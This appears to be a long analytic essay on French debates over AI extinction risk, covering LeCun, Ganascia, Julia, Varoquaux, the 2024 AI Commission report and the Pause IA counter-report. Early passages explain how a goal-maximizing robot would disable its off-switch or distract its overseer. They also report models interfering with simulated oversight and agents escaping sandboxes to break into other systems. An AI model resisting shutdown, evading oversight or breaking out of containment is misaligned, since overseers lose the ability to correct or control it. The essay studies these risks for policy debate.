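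Bengio replied to Griffiths that even without any such drive, survival is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, because an agent that no longer exists cannot achieve anything. Control over its surroundings, including people, is useful for the same reason. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made this point to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, using the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

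Suppose a robot scores one point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the switch alone and one point if it disables the switch first. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

LeCun would put safeguards into the objective. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for touching the switch is enough to stop the robot from doing so. But the robot might instead distract the person who was about to use the switch, or lock the door, and the designers have to think of each trick or find a general rule that covers them all. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it learns something about their wishes when they try to switch it off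 and has a reason to comply.

The orangutan example is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings ambition. Bengio and Russell do not hold that view, and even an orangutan with no interest in rank will resist capture.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on this dispute. In laboratory tests, models with an assigned goal have interfered with simulated oversight. In 2026, some agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of their test environments and broke into other computer systems. LeCun said these agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

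The incidents fit Bengio's argument that agents will pursue an assigned task by means their makers never intended. LeCun is right that nothing here points to a hunger for power, but Bengio's argument does not predict one. The incidents also do not show that such an agent could withstand a determined effort to stop it, and LeCun considers all of them preventable. But his confidence in 2023 rested partly on sandboxes. He told Griffiths then that developers would keep early systems inside them and could always switch the program off.

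Mitchell relied more on the resilience of society. She thought institutions and existing technology would absorb a sudden shock, and that of the dangers the other side listed, only people misusing AI was plausible. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 percent of the audience backed the motion before the debate and 33 percent opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell had gained a few points by the final vote, but most of the audience still sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

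### Jet engines and guardrails

LeCun told Griffiths that asking for safe human-level AI today is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that engineers refined turbojet designs over decades without discovering a general principle of safety, and that two-engine airliners now cross half the world at high speed. He doubted that General Electric or the French manufacturer Snecma had a separate safety department, since he thought a better engine was also a safer one.

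Much practical knowledge about safety does come from building things. But public authorities must also certify an aircraft engine before it carries passengers, so safety never depended solely on manufacturers' own interest in quality. When an engine fails, investigators can examine the wreckage and correct the design, whereas people who fear loss of control of AI think the worst failure might leave nobody able to correct anything.

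LeCun calls that fear "ridiculous". He expects systems with the intelligence of a cat or a parrot long before anything superhuman, with time to improve the guardrails at each stage. He also expects many developers to be working at once, so that if one system goes rogue, the others can act as a police force against it. If safety proves impossible, he thinks people will give up, as they did with nuclear-powered cars. These forecasts are reasonable, but they assume that weaker systems will reveal the faults of stronger ones, and that companies will abandon a product worth far more than a nuclear car.

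LeCun calls his own design objective-driven AI. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. The system then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total score. Part of the score measures the distance from the goal, and the rest comes from guardrails, fixed terms that penalize unsafe states at every step of the predicted path, including the last. LeCun prefers this to fine-tuning, which trains good behaviour into a language model through examples and leaves gaps wherever a request resembles none of them.

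This kind of guardrail has a real advantage because it applies each time the system chooses an action. But a rule against hurting people works only if the world model predicts the injury and the cost function identifies it as one. The design is also openly a machine that searches for the most efficient way to reach its goal, like Russell's coffee robot. LeCun admits much of this. He told Fridman that there would be no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety, and that guardrails would sometimes be wrong. He told Griffiths that nobody had built the design yet, "so we don't know if it works."

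In the same interview, LeCun called current language models "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. He was not worried, because he believed his own design offered a solution. He also doubted that larger language models would ever reach human-level intelligence. More than three years later, language models still power the leading AI systems and can do far more than they could then. If LeCun was right that they are unsafe but wrong about their limits, there is good reason to worry.

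### LeCun in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) and a professor at New York University. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. His company's prospects depend on his being right about this.

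LeCun told Forlini in October that he was not worried "at all" about extinction, and he described public warnings by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as destructive. He had told Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

LeCun expects people to stay in charge even of machines that surpass them. He and Manyika compare the future scientist to the supervisor of a brilliant doctoral student. "We will still be their boss," LeCun says. The Riemann proof supports him up to a point. Nobody could read its 17 million lines, but mathematicians knew within a day that they could trust the result because they had an exact statement of what they wanted and a program that could test for it. A government or company that asks an AI system for an economic policy or a security plan has no such statement or program.

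### Ganascia, Julia and Varoquaux

Other French skeptics reach similar conclusions for different reasons, some of which conflict with LeCun's. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University and a former chair of the CNRS ethics committee, published *Le Mythe de la singularité* in 2017. The singularity is a supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves so fast that people lose any influence over events. Ganascia argues that those who predict it treat Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, as a law of nature, and assume that more computing power must eventually produce intelligence. He also separates two meanings of autonomy. A machine can act for a long time without human intervention, but it does not choose its own ends as a person does.

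His criticism works well against anyone who predicts the date of the singularity by extrapolating a curve. It has less force against Bengio and Russell, whose argument does not depend on Moore's law or on a machine choosing its own goals. They argue that the danger comes from goals that people give a machine and specify badly.

Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri and later became Renault's chief scientist, called his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). He prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and sees AI as a box of tools. As with a hammer, the user decides whether to drive a nail or break a skull. Julia does not expect present mathematical methods to yield general intelligence, and he has long maintained that a car able to drive itself anywhere, in all conditions, will never exist. LeCun, by contrast,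 has no doubt that machines will match human intelligence and has devoted his career to making them do so.

The hammer comparison places responsibility on human beings, as the law usually does. But it no longer describes the technology well, because an agent that plans and carries out hundreds of steps makes many choices its user never sees.

Gaël Varoquaux, a research director at Inria and a creator of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, asks for evidence. He sat on the AI Commission with LeCun and Julia, and presented the commission's analysis at a conference in Shanghai in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (2024). He cited studies of mammography, hospital planning and customer service as evidence of AI's benefits. He also thought there was a bubble in AI, and showed that the largest training runs had come to use more computation than the biggest supercomputer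 can perform in a day. In a 2024 paper with Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, he argued that building ever-larger models brings poor returns on many tasks and concentrates power in the few companies that can afford it.

Varoquaux's list of risks in Shanghai includes "critical emergent behavior", meaning dangerous abilities or conduct that appear without anyone having planned them, but it comes last among the systemic risks. He then gave separate slides to misinformation, privacy, bias, energy use and the concentration of power, and none to emergent behaviour. That follows from his method, since researchers had documented the other harms. But requiring documented harm suits mammography better than a catastrophe that could happen only once. The results of 2026 weaken any suggestion that large models had little left to gain, but not his concern about who can pay for them.

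Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who works at Inria in Paris, treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He told the newspaper *Libération* in October 2026 that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd idea (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He didn't mind people discussing it, but he thought making it the main topic of public debate was very harmful.

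### French-speaking researchers who disagree

Bengio, who was born in Paris, is the best-known French-speaking scientist among those worried about existential risk, and Sifakis signed the extinction statement. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a French mathematician known for his YouTube channel Science4All, and El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued in *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019) that making AI reliably beneficial was urgent and should begin with the algorithms that already choose what billions of people watch. Before the Munk debate, LeCun, by contrast, cited the removal of hate speech and terrorist propaganda from social media as a case where AI is the solution.

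*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, a 2022 paper that Hoang and El Mhamdi also co-wrote with others, argues that a very accurate model has to memorize large amounts of data, much of it written by users. Some of those users are malicious or fake, and others have revealed private information. The paper concludes that known statistical limits make it very unlikely that anyone can build a large AI model that is both highly accurate and secure.

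LeCun agrees that nobody can make today's language models fully safe, and he expects better designs to replace them. Hoang thinks companies should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

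## The 2024 AI Commission report

The government gave LeCun, Julia and Varoquaux a formal say in French policy on 19 September 2023 by appointing them to the AI Commission. In the report it gave Macron in March 2024, the commission directly answered the extinction statement, which Macron did not do in his speeches. It told the public not to be afraid of AI and asked the state for about 27 billion euros.

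### The members and their mandate

According to *AI* (2024), the English edition of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, the government wanted proposals that would "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". Anne Bouverot chaired the commission with Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France who studies innovation and shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

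Varoquaux counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society among the 15 members. LeCun worked for Meta, Joëlle Barral for Google, Arthur Mensch for Mistral AI, Julia for Renault, Nozha Boujemaa for Ikea and Bernard Charlès for the software company Dassault Systèmes. Cédric O, the former digital minister, was advising Mistral AI. Varoquaux and Isabelle Ryl came from Inria, and Alexandra Bensamoun taught law. The others were Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist; Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the state's digital advisory council; and Martin Tisné, who ran a philanthropy concerned with AI. The members served in a personal capacity, but three worked for companies that built large models and had an interest in light regulation. Those three also knew the technology better than almost anyone else the government could have asked.

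Fifteen rapporteurs assisted them. The whole group met every Friday at the Collège de France, held 23 plenary sessions, heard about 600 experts and representatives of interested groups, and consulted the public online. A chart in the report divides the group's expertise into five fields, none of them the safety of AI systems: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs.

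Members gave the report their "general approval", and the commission described its recommendations as a majority consensus, so individual members are not responsible for every sentence. LeCun and Julia disagree about the prospects of human-level AI, but both could accept a report that said little about its consequences.

### A plan for catching up

The 25 recommendations would cost about 5 billion euros a year for five years, or 0.3 percent of public spending. The commission argued that France had missed most of the gains from earlier digital technology and was about to miss those from AI. Investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France, and still three or four times higher after adjusting for wealth. The commission estimated that if French companies adopted AI widely, annual growth could double for a time, and the economy would be 250 to 420 billion euros larger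 after ten years.

The commission proposed a 10-billion-euro fund called France & AI, tax credits for companies that rent computing power in France, faster access to health data, and an "AI exception" to free public researchers from paperwork.

| Purpose | Cost over five years, in millions of euros |
|---|---|
| European chips for AI | 7,700 |
| Digital tools and AI in public services | 5,500 |
| Investment in digital companies and in the transformation of businesses | 3,600 |
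| Health data and care | 3,000 |
| Diplomacy for a global governance of AI | 300 |
| Evaluation of AI systems | 15 |
| All 25 recommendations | about 27,400 |

The report would give evaluation three million euros a year, about one euro in every 1,800. Testing models is much cheaper than making chips, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in importance. Still, that sum would pay for perhaps 30 specialists and little computing power. In 2023 the British government gave 100 million pounds to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

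The commission often wrote about control, by which it usually meant control by France. It warned that a country without its own AI industry would be "losing control of our future", because it would depend on systems that others had developed. The signatories of the extinction statement feared that people might lose influence over events altogether, a loss that a French company could cause as easily as an American one.

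### The footnote and the word "today"

In section 1.2 of its report, part of a chapter called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it," the commission asked, "Should we be afraid of AI?" It answered no, but said people should be vigilant, as with any tool. It continued, "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity."

The commission then described the warning it was answering. It wrote that in the spring of 2023, 60 experts and celebrities had urged the world to take the risk of extinction from an AI that escaped control as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. This is the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, but footnote 9, attached to the same sentence, cites the pause letter of 22 March 2023, a different organization's call for a moratorium.

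The figure of 60 matches neither the pause letter, which had about 1,100 signatures within a week, nor the extinction statement, which more than 350 people had signed when it came out. The commission also attributed the risk to AI getting out of control, but the 22-word statement doesn't specify a cause. It would also cover a pathogen that terrorists designed with a perfectly obedient AI system.

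These are small slips in a 126-page report, but they suggest that nobody on the commission or its staff read the two texts side by side, although both are short and the section was written to answer one of them.

A more serious weakness is the word "today", which limits the claim to existing systems. The pause letter concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4, which did not yet exist, and the extinction statement sets no date. A signatory of either could agree that the chatbots of March 2024 would not end humanity and still consider later systems a threat.

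The reassurance was still worth printing because it was true and a worried reader might not have known it. Almost two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still saw no immediate risk of loss of control. But such a reassurance applies only to existing models and has to be reassessed when better ones arrive. The commission partly recognized this. It called for a review of its measures every year, or more often if innovation stayed rapid, and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

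### Trains, electricity and many tools

The commission then argued from history that every technology that transformed daily life frightened people at first, and that some of the fears were imaginary and others real. People once thought that the speed of trains would blind passengers and that railway tunnels were unhealthy and dangerous. In 1900 they worried about electrocution in the street, and the report reproduces an anti-electricity drawing from that year.

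Most predictions of disaster fail, so someone who knew only that people feared AI would be right to start with a low estimate of the danger. The comparison with past technologies supports little beyond that starting point. The commission drew its examples from technologies that turned out well enough to become part of everyday life. A list that included asbestos and leaded petrol, which industry defended for decades, would support a different conclusion. The heads of three leading AI laboratories also signed the extinction statement, whereas George Stephenson and other railway pioneers did not warn that locomotives might wipe out humanity.

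The absence of past disasters is also weaker evidence against the risk of extinction than against the risk of lesser accidents, because if an invention had wiped out a civilization, nobody would be left to consult its records.

The commission accepted that railway accidents had required action from public authorities and concluded that AI would too, in proportion to the risk. Its examples support this modest conclusion, but they don't show how large the risk is.

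The commission added that there would be many tools with AI functions and no single "AI". A tool for health care carries different risks from one for online advertising, so each needs its own precautions. This is sound advice for a hospital and fits Macron's preference for regulating uses. But the report's introduction describes how companies train a few foundation models on vast amounts of data, then adapt them to many tasks. The commission cited a ranking of 30 leading models, which came from only 12 companies. If one of these models has a dangerous ability or a hidden fault, every product built on it may share the problem, and the authorities for medicine and advertising would each see only part of it.

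### Weapons and computer intrusion

The commission sorted risks into imperfection, malicious use and effects on society as a whole. It made two claims about malicious use that can be checked against later evidence.

The commission wrote that generative AI did not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. Its only source for this claim is a red-team study that Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in January 2024. The researchers asked small teams to play the attacker and plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two sets.

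The study was good evidence to cite in early 2024, and better than most people had. But it covered only biological attacks, so the commission had no source for its claims about chemical and physical weapons. The study also had so few teams that a modest benefit from the model could have gone unnoticed, and its result applied only to 2023 models.

The commission's sentence was based on tests that newer models had made obsolete by 2026, so a government could no longer rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Those tests did not prove that the models would help, and making a weapon still takes materials and laboratory skill, but the companies no longer treated their models as equivalent to a search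 engine.

The commission saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently change the balance between computer criminals and the people who protect the public from them, provided the protectors could adopt the technology themselves. Both qualifications, "permanently" and "provided", became important in April 2026, when Anthropic caused alarm by announcing Mythos, a model it presented as very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, browsers and operating systems. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), by France's advisory Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, described reactions ranging from panic to denial, and began its own analysis with the point that attack and defence have always competed in this field.

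The same ability can also be used for defence. Campus Cyber (2026), a French centre that brings together cybersecurity companies and public agencies, listed writing and checking patches, hardening software and repairing flaws faster among the uses. A company that runs such a model on its own code can find a flaw before a criminal does. However, it then has to get the repair onto every machine that uses the software, and an attacker needs only one that it missed. Banks can probably keep up, but a small commune that runs its civil registry on old computers may not, and the condition the commission set with the word "provided" is hard for such places to meet.

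In 2024 the commission also thought of cyber risk as criminals using AI as a tool. By August 2026 the CEA, a large public research body, was asking in *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026) whether language models had become hackers themselves. It was responding to a security incident during an OpenAI model evaluation that involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A break-in that no human attacker ordered does not clearly fit any of the commission's three categories.

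### Machines that overtake people

The chart of risks in section 1.2 lists "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident" under effects on society. The first is the closest the chart comes to loss of control, but the accompanying text does not explain the phrase. It discusses jobs and the concentration of AI in a few hands, and then the existential threat in general terms. "No AI is yet capable of surpassing human intelligence in all tasks," the commission wrote, "let alone posing an existential threat".

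In this sentence, the commission gives the lack of superhuman machines as the reason for calm. Some 30 pages later, in section 1.12, it said that people should prepare for an AI smarter than they are. It expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas. Models would learn to reason, do mathematics and understand the physical world, and by the end of the decade assistants would probably support people in every task. Robots would take longer, because machines often struggle with what people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

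The commission correctly predicted that AI would excel at mathematics while household robots remained rare. Many commentators in 2024 would have dismissed the prediction about mathematics. The commission took seriously how capable the technology could become.

The commission did not return to its earlier argument that people are safe because no machine surpasses them in everything. That argument weakens with each area in which machines pull ahead. Section 1.12 has a paragraph on how the future might go wrong, in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers find themselves out of place beside more competent machines, and a few companies absorb most of the wealth. The paragraph does not mention extinction or the possibility that people could no longer correct or switch off the machines that had overtaken them. The commission could have argued, as LeCun does, that superior machines would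 remain obedient, but it did not address the subject.

The commission assured readers that superiority "will not be sudden". Gradual progress would help, as LeCun also argues, but the commission gave no reason to expect it, and steady progress can still be fast. At the seven-month doubling time in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of task that an agent can handle more than triples between one annual review and the next and grows almost elevenfold in two years. Steady progress can also cross an important threshold without any visible jump. For example, an agent that almost manages to copy itself to another computer poses little danger, but a slight improvement may let it succeed.

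### The alpha and omega

In the conclusion of section 1.2, the commission conceded that AI could create risks "even for humanity as a whole". It wrote that existential risks were still hypothetical and might never materialize, so they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". The commission nevertheless thought these risks called for vigilance, and that France therefore had to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, anticipate new risks and respond to them at home and abroad.

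Few people had asked for AI policy to deal only with existential risk. The extinction statement calls it "a global priority", and the pause letter also discusses propaganda and jobs. The commission may have been thinking of the Bletchley Park meeting, since it complained in another chapter that existential risk had dominated the discussion there. A government could reasonably fear that the subject would crowd out all others at a series of summits. But rejecting an exclusive focus on existential risk doesn't settle how much attention it should get.

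Calling the risk hypothetical does not show that it is a distraction. A one-in-a-thousand chance of AI killing everyone in France would amount to 68,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on French roads in 20 years, and no minister would call road safety a distraction. A skeptic can object that the one in a thousand is made up, and that a government cannot act on every invented probability. That objection is fair, and it is a good reason to find out more about the risk, for which the commission set aside 15 million euros.

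The commission was more willing to act on uncertain benefits than on uncertain risks. It thought AI might permanently raise the growth rate by speeding up innovation, and it recommended billions in investment while admitting that this effect was uncertain. It could draw some evidence of benefits from comparisons with electricity and computers, and from its study of employment in French firms that adopted AI early. Nobody had comparable data on extinction, but that may not fully explain why the commission recommended little more than vigilance against the risk.

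### The co-chairs before parliament

Aghion and Bouverot presented the report to parliament on 26 March 2024, at a joint meeting of OPECST and the Senate's delegation for long-term planning. Two deputies and 21 senators attended. According to OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who chaired OPECST, asked for less science fiction and more action. By science fiction he meant both the fear that AI would replace humans and cause mass unemployment, and the hope that it would be a miracle solution for growth.

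Bouverot said that AI, like any technology, carried risks, "notably" to society and the environment. She said governments had noticed the harm from social networks too late, and she wanted to avoid repeating that mistake. That is a good argument for studying dangers early, and it applies at least as well to loss of control, which she did not mention. She regretted that the commission had not dealt better with the environment, and she pointed to a new institute on AI and society that would study the risks of AI's uses independently of the large technology companies.

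Aghion described the fear of AI as a fear of unemployment and of power and wealth in too few hands. He also told the meeting that AI can improve itself, and gave this as one reason it could be an extraordinary tool for research. People who worry about extinction often start from the same observation, because a self-improving system might advance faster than anyone can check it. None of the parliamentarians took up the point. Aghion said "the great risk" was missing AI altogether. He said that countries that had stayed out of earlier technological revolutions had lost economic rank and become dominated by others.

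Eleven parliamentarians asked questions about medical data, the French language, semiconductors, rural areas, deepfakes and cost. Pascale Gruny, a conservative senator, asked how communes would protect themselves from computer attacks, and neither co-chair answered her. Sylvie Vermeillet asked whether AI might develop at the expense of human intelligence. Extinction and loss of control never came up, although the report had raised both two weeks earlier. Their absence therefore reflects the legislators' interests as much as the co-chairs' views.

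Pierre Henriet, a deputy, asked who would make sure the recommendations took effect. Bouverot replied by asking him whether the commission might request a follow-up every six months. Aghion, speaking less than three months before Macron dissolved the National Assembly, hoped for a national union on AI that would outlast changes of government.

### The World AI Organization

The commission counted at least 50 international initiatives on AI and found none of them binding. It wanted France to use the coming summit to found a World AI Organization. The organization would set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, assess the state of knowledge as the IPCC does for climate, and choose strategic directions for projects in the general interest.

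States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats. Individual representatives of research, public-interest organizations, companies and territories would hold the other half, because the commission thought that governments alone could no longer control a technology that private companies develop. A specialized body with guarantees of impartiality could write the audit standards. The proposal was ambitious for a commission with so many executives, and it went well beyond what governments had agreed at Bletchley Park. An organization with binding standards could in principle have set limits for the most dangerous models, and it would also have given companies a vote on the rules that applied to them.

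The Paris summit did not create the World AI Organization that the commission had proposed. The French government's list of AI launches includes smaller projects, such as a comparison of the energy use of more than 200 models and a ranking of the security of AI systems. The proposal already had competitors before the summit. In a parliamentary report of November 2024, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compared about ten projects for the global governance of AI. The commission's idea of an international fund for AI in the public interest had more success, and Tisné helped launch a foundation of that kind, Current AI, at the summit.

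The commission's industrial plans fared no better than its safety plans, because money was short for both. The Cour des comptes found that the state had planned 1.1 billion euros for the second phase of its AI strategy, from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. By 30 June 2025, it had used 35 percent of the funds. The commission had wanted more than four times that 1.1 billion euros every year.

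### From evaluation to INESIA

The commission asked for less on evaluation in its detailed chapter than in section 1.2, where it had called for the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems in order to anticipate new risks. The detailed chapter deals mainly with false answers, discrimination, leaks of confidential data and the certification of products that contain AI, such as X-ray machines. The commission also called red-teaming promising, but noted that experts did not yet agree on how to do it well.

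The commission opposed a single French authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", for enforcing the AI Act. It argued that one office would make the French system less resilient and slow the growth of expertise in the authorities for each sector. Supervision by sector is reasonable for X-ray machines and banks, but a model that can help someone design a virus doesn't belong to any sector. The commission left the most capable general-purpose models largely to the new European AI Office in Brussels.

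Ten months later, on 31 January 2025, the government inaugurated INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, just before the summit. The institute fits this preference for spreading the work because it brings together four existing bodies: ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency; Inria; PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital platforms; and LNE, the national testing laboratory (LNE, 2025). LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, from language software to robots.

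INESIA has no legal personality, as Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* explains, so it cannot hire staff or sign contracts in its own name and depends on what its four members contribute. It works under the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise and the prime minister's office for defence and national security, whose involvement suggests that the state saw risks in AI beyond faulty products. According to the two Inria officials interviewed in the Inria piece, the members had been working together on evaluation for over a year, so the AI Commission does not deserve all the credit for the institute.

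The government presented INESIA in *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* as a way to create trust in AI and as a first in Europe. Britain had founded its institute in November 2023, so the second claim can be true only within the European Union. Trust was also the commission's main reason for wanting evaluation, because hospitals and companies will not buy systems they cannot rely on. An institute with that purpose can still discover that a model is dangerous, but publishing the result is harder if its government expects it to encourage people to use AI.

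LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported on 1 October that Inria was launching a research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, with a budget of 13.5 million euros. The commission had asked for nearly the same amount two and a half years earlier.

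## The 2024 counter-report and the French critics of the official line

The most detailed French criticism of the AI Commission came from volunteers. In 2024 Maxime Fournes of Pause IA, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, led the writing of a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). It disputed the commission's reasoning and the independence of some of its members.

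The volunteers spent about 400 hours on the counter-report, or eleven to twelve weeks of full-time work for one person in France. The commission had 15 rapporteurs and six months. Fourteen experts reviewed the counter-report and could endorse all of it or only the parts they agreed with, but they did not endorse its recommendations. Five organizations also supported the counter-report.

An English draft of the summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, uses harsher language than the version the volunteers published. The draft recommends removing members with conflicts of interest from the commission and adding people with other expertise, although the commission had already delivered its report. It also recommends an urgent consultation with AI safety specialists, an addendum on the risks the commission had ignored, and a public debate.

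### Seven criticisms

The draft accuses the commission of ignoring the warnings of most AI experts, failing to anticipate near-term progress and leaving out the field of AI safety. It also accuses the commission of distorting data to support an optimistic view, playing down risks to jobs and computer security, neglecting the precautionary principle, and producing a less rigorous report than similar ones abroad. The published version adds a criticism about recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which videos and posts people see.

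AI safety researchers look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend, to understand its internal workings, to test it for dangerous abilities and to keep control of it if it does not follow instructions. The commission discussed red-teaming and the evaluation of advanced systems, so the draft slightly overstates the omission of this field when it calls it complete. But the commission did not discuss how anyone would keep more capable machines under control, which is the problem the field exists to solve.

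The draft's charge that the commission judged risks only by past capabilities is partly right. The commission did write about "today's AI" and rely on a test of 2023 models. But its own forecast of machines overtaking people contradicts the draft's further claim that it implicitly assumed a sudden halt in technological progress. The commission's mistake was to leave that forecast out when it assessed most of the dangers.

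The draft summary does not name the foreign reports it refers to. A reasonable comparison is the discussion paper on frontier AI that the British government published in October 2023, five months before the French commission reported. The paper had a separate section on loss of control, which explained why experts disagree about it. The French commission could have done the same in two or three pages. But British officials wrote their paper for a summit on safety, while the French government had asked its commission how to put the country at the forefront of AI. That explains part of the difference, and the commission could answer its question competently without covering loss of control.

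The draft contradicts itself on expert opinion, referring in one place to "a significant portion of AI experts" and in another to a majority. Katja Grace and colleagues had published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in January 2024, in which between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey supports the weaker phrase, and it is enough to show that the commission should have explained why it disagreed.

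The campaigners also noticed that the commission had confused the extinction statement with the pause letter. But they wrongly claimed that the commission "mocks" warnings of existential risk, when it had called for vigilance against that risk.

The draft's most serious accusation is that the commission "openly manipulates data" on employment. According to the draft, the commission called one method inconclusive and, two sentences later, credited it with showing a positive effect on jobs. It then cited an estimate that 30 percent of work was at risk of replacement and drew no conclusion from it. This would be bad reasoning, but it would not prove an intention to deceive. A more useful objection is that the French firms the commission cites, which adopted AI early and then hired more people, may have grown by taking customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. Their hiring is therefore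 weak evidence about national employment.

On computer security, the campaigners pointed to competitions in which AI had outperformed 88 percent of human hackers, and complained that the commission had dismissed the danger in two sentences. Competition puzzles have already been solved by somebody, so they are an imperfect guide to attacks on real software. Later events favored the critics. The French safety organization CeSIA reported in a spring 2026 newsletter, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, that Anthropic's model Mythos had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The model found them in collaboration with Firefox's developer, Mozilla, and this was the kind of defensive use the commission had hoped for.

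In France, the precautionary principle is set out in the Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional rank. It requires public authorities to assess risks and take provisional, proportionate measures when serious and irreversible damage to the environment is possible but uncertain. The campaigners wanted the government to apply the same reasoning to AI. The government could make that political choice, but the Charter does not oblige it to.

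### Four members and their interests

The counter-report alleges that LeCun (then at Meta), Arthur Mensch (Mistral AI), Joëlle Barral (Google) and Cédric O (the former digital minister) had conflicts of interest. Under French law, a conflict of interest exists when other interests could influence, or appear to influence, the impartial exercise of a function. *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), an opinion from HATVP, the authority that supervises the ethics of public officials, applies this definition to former ministers. If the same standard is applied to an advisory commission, the appearance of influence is enough to establish a conflict, without proof that a member's judgement was biased.

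Mensch had the most obvious interest, since a young French AI developer like his could expect to benefit from both the investment fund and the tax credits that the commission recommended.

Meta, LeCun's employer until late 2025, released its models for anyone to download, and strict duties on developers would have made that harder. But his view of extinction risk did not change when he left. This is some evidence that the view was his own, though his new company also gives him a commercial interest.

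The charge against Barral is accurate about her employer, but it is a weak explanation of the commission's skepticism. The head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement, so an employee who repeated his position would have been more worried than the commission was.

The counter-report makes a factual error about Cédric O. It states that the ethics authority, the HATVP, had barred him from holding shares in technology companies, but the authority's opinion contains no such general ban. It allowed him to set up a consulting firm and forbade him to work for, advise or invest in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or made certain official decisions about as a minister during the previous three years, or in companies closely tied to one. Breaking the underlying law carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 200,000 euros. The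 authority also urged particular caution with digital companies and suggested that he consult it before investing in one or taking one as a client. Mistral AI was founded in April 2023, eleven months after he left office, so he could not have supervised it as a minister.

Other conditions in the opinion are more relevant to his seat on the commission. Until 20 May 2025, he could not lobby the ministries responsible for the economy and digital affairs in his private work, or provide them with services. He also could not lobby ministers who had served with him and were still in office. In November 2023, while he sat on the commission, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) cleared him to join the board of Artefact, a digital consulting company, with similar limits on his contacts. Accepting an official invitation to advise the government is different from lobbying it for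 a client, and neither opinion shows that he broke a rule. Still, the government had given a seat on an AI commission to a man whom its own ethics authority had barred from lobbying the digital ministry in his private work.

O answered questions about his change of roles on 13 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026) records that the chair, Philippe Latombe, introduced him as a co-founder of Mistral AI who had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024 and held shares in it through his consulting company. The commission reported in March 2024, so he had been working for Mistral AI during most of its deliberations, and the counter-report was right in substance about his interest.

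Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, suggested that O's position on the AI Act had shifted as he moved from the government to the company. O, who was under oath, said his positions had not changed by "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He argued that the law had changed instead, since the original version regulated uses and the provisions he objected to appeared only in September 2023, after he had left office. But the European Parliament's version of June 2023 already contained duties for the developers of foundation models, and governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI before he left office.

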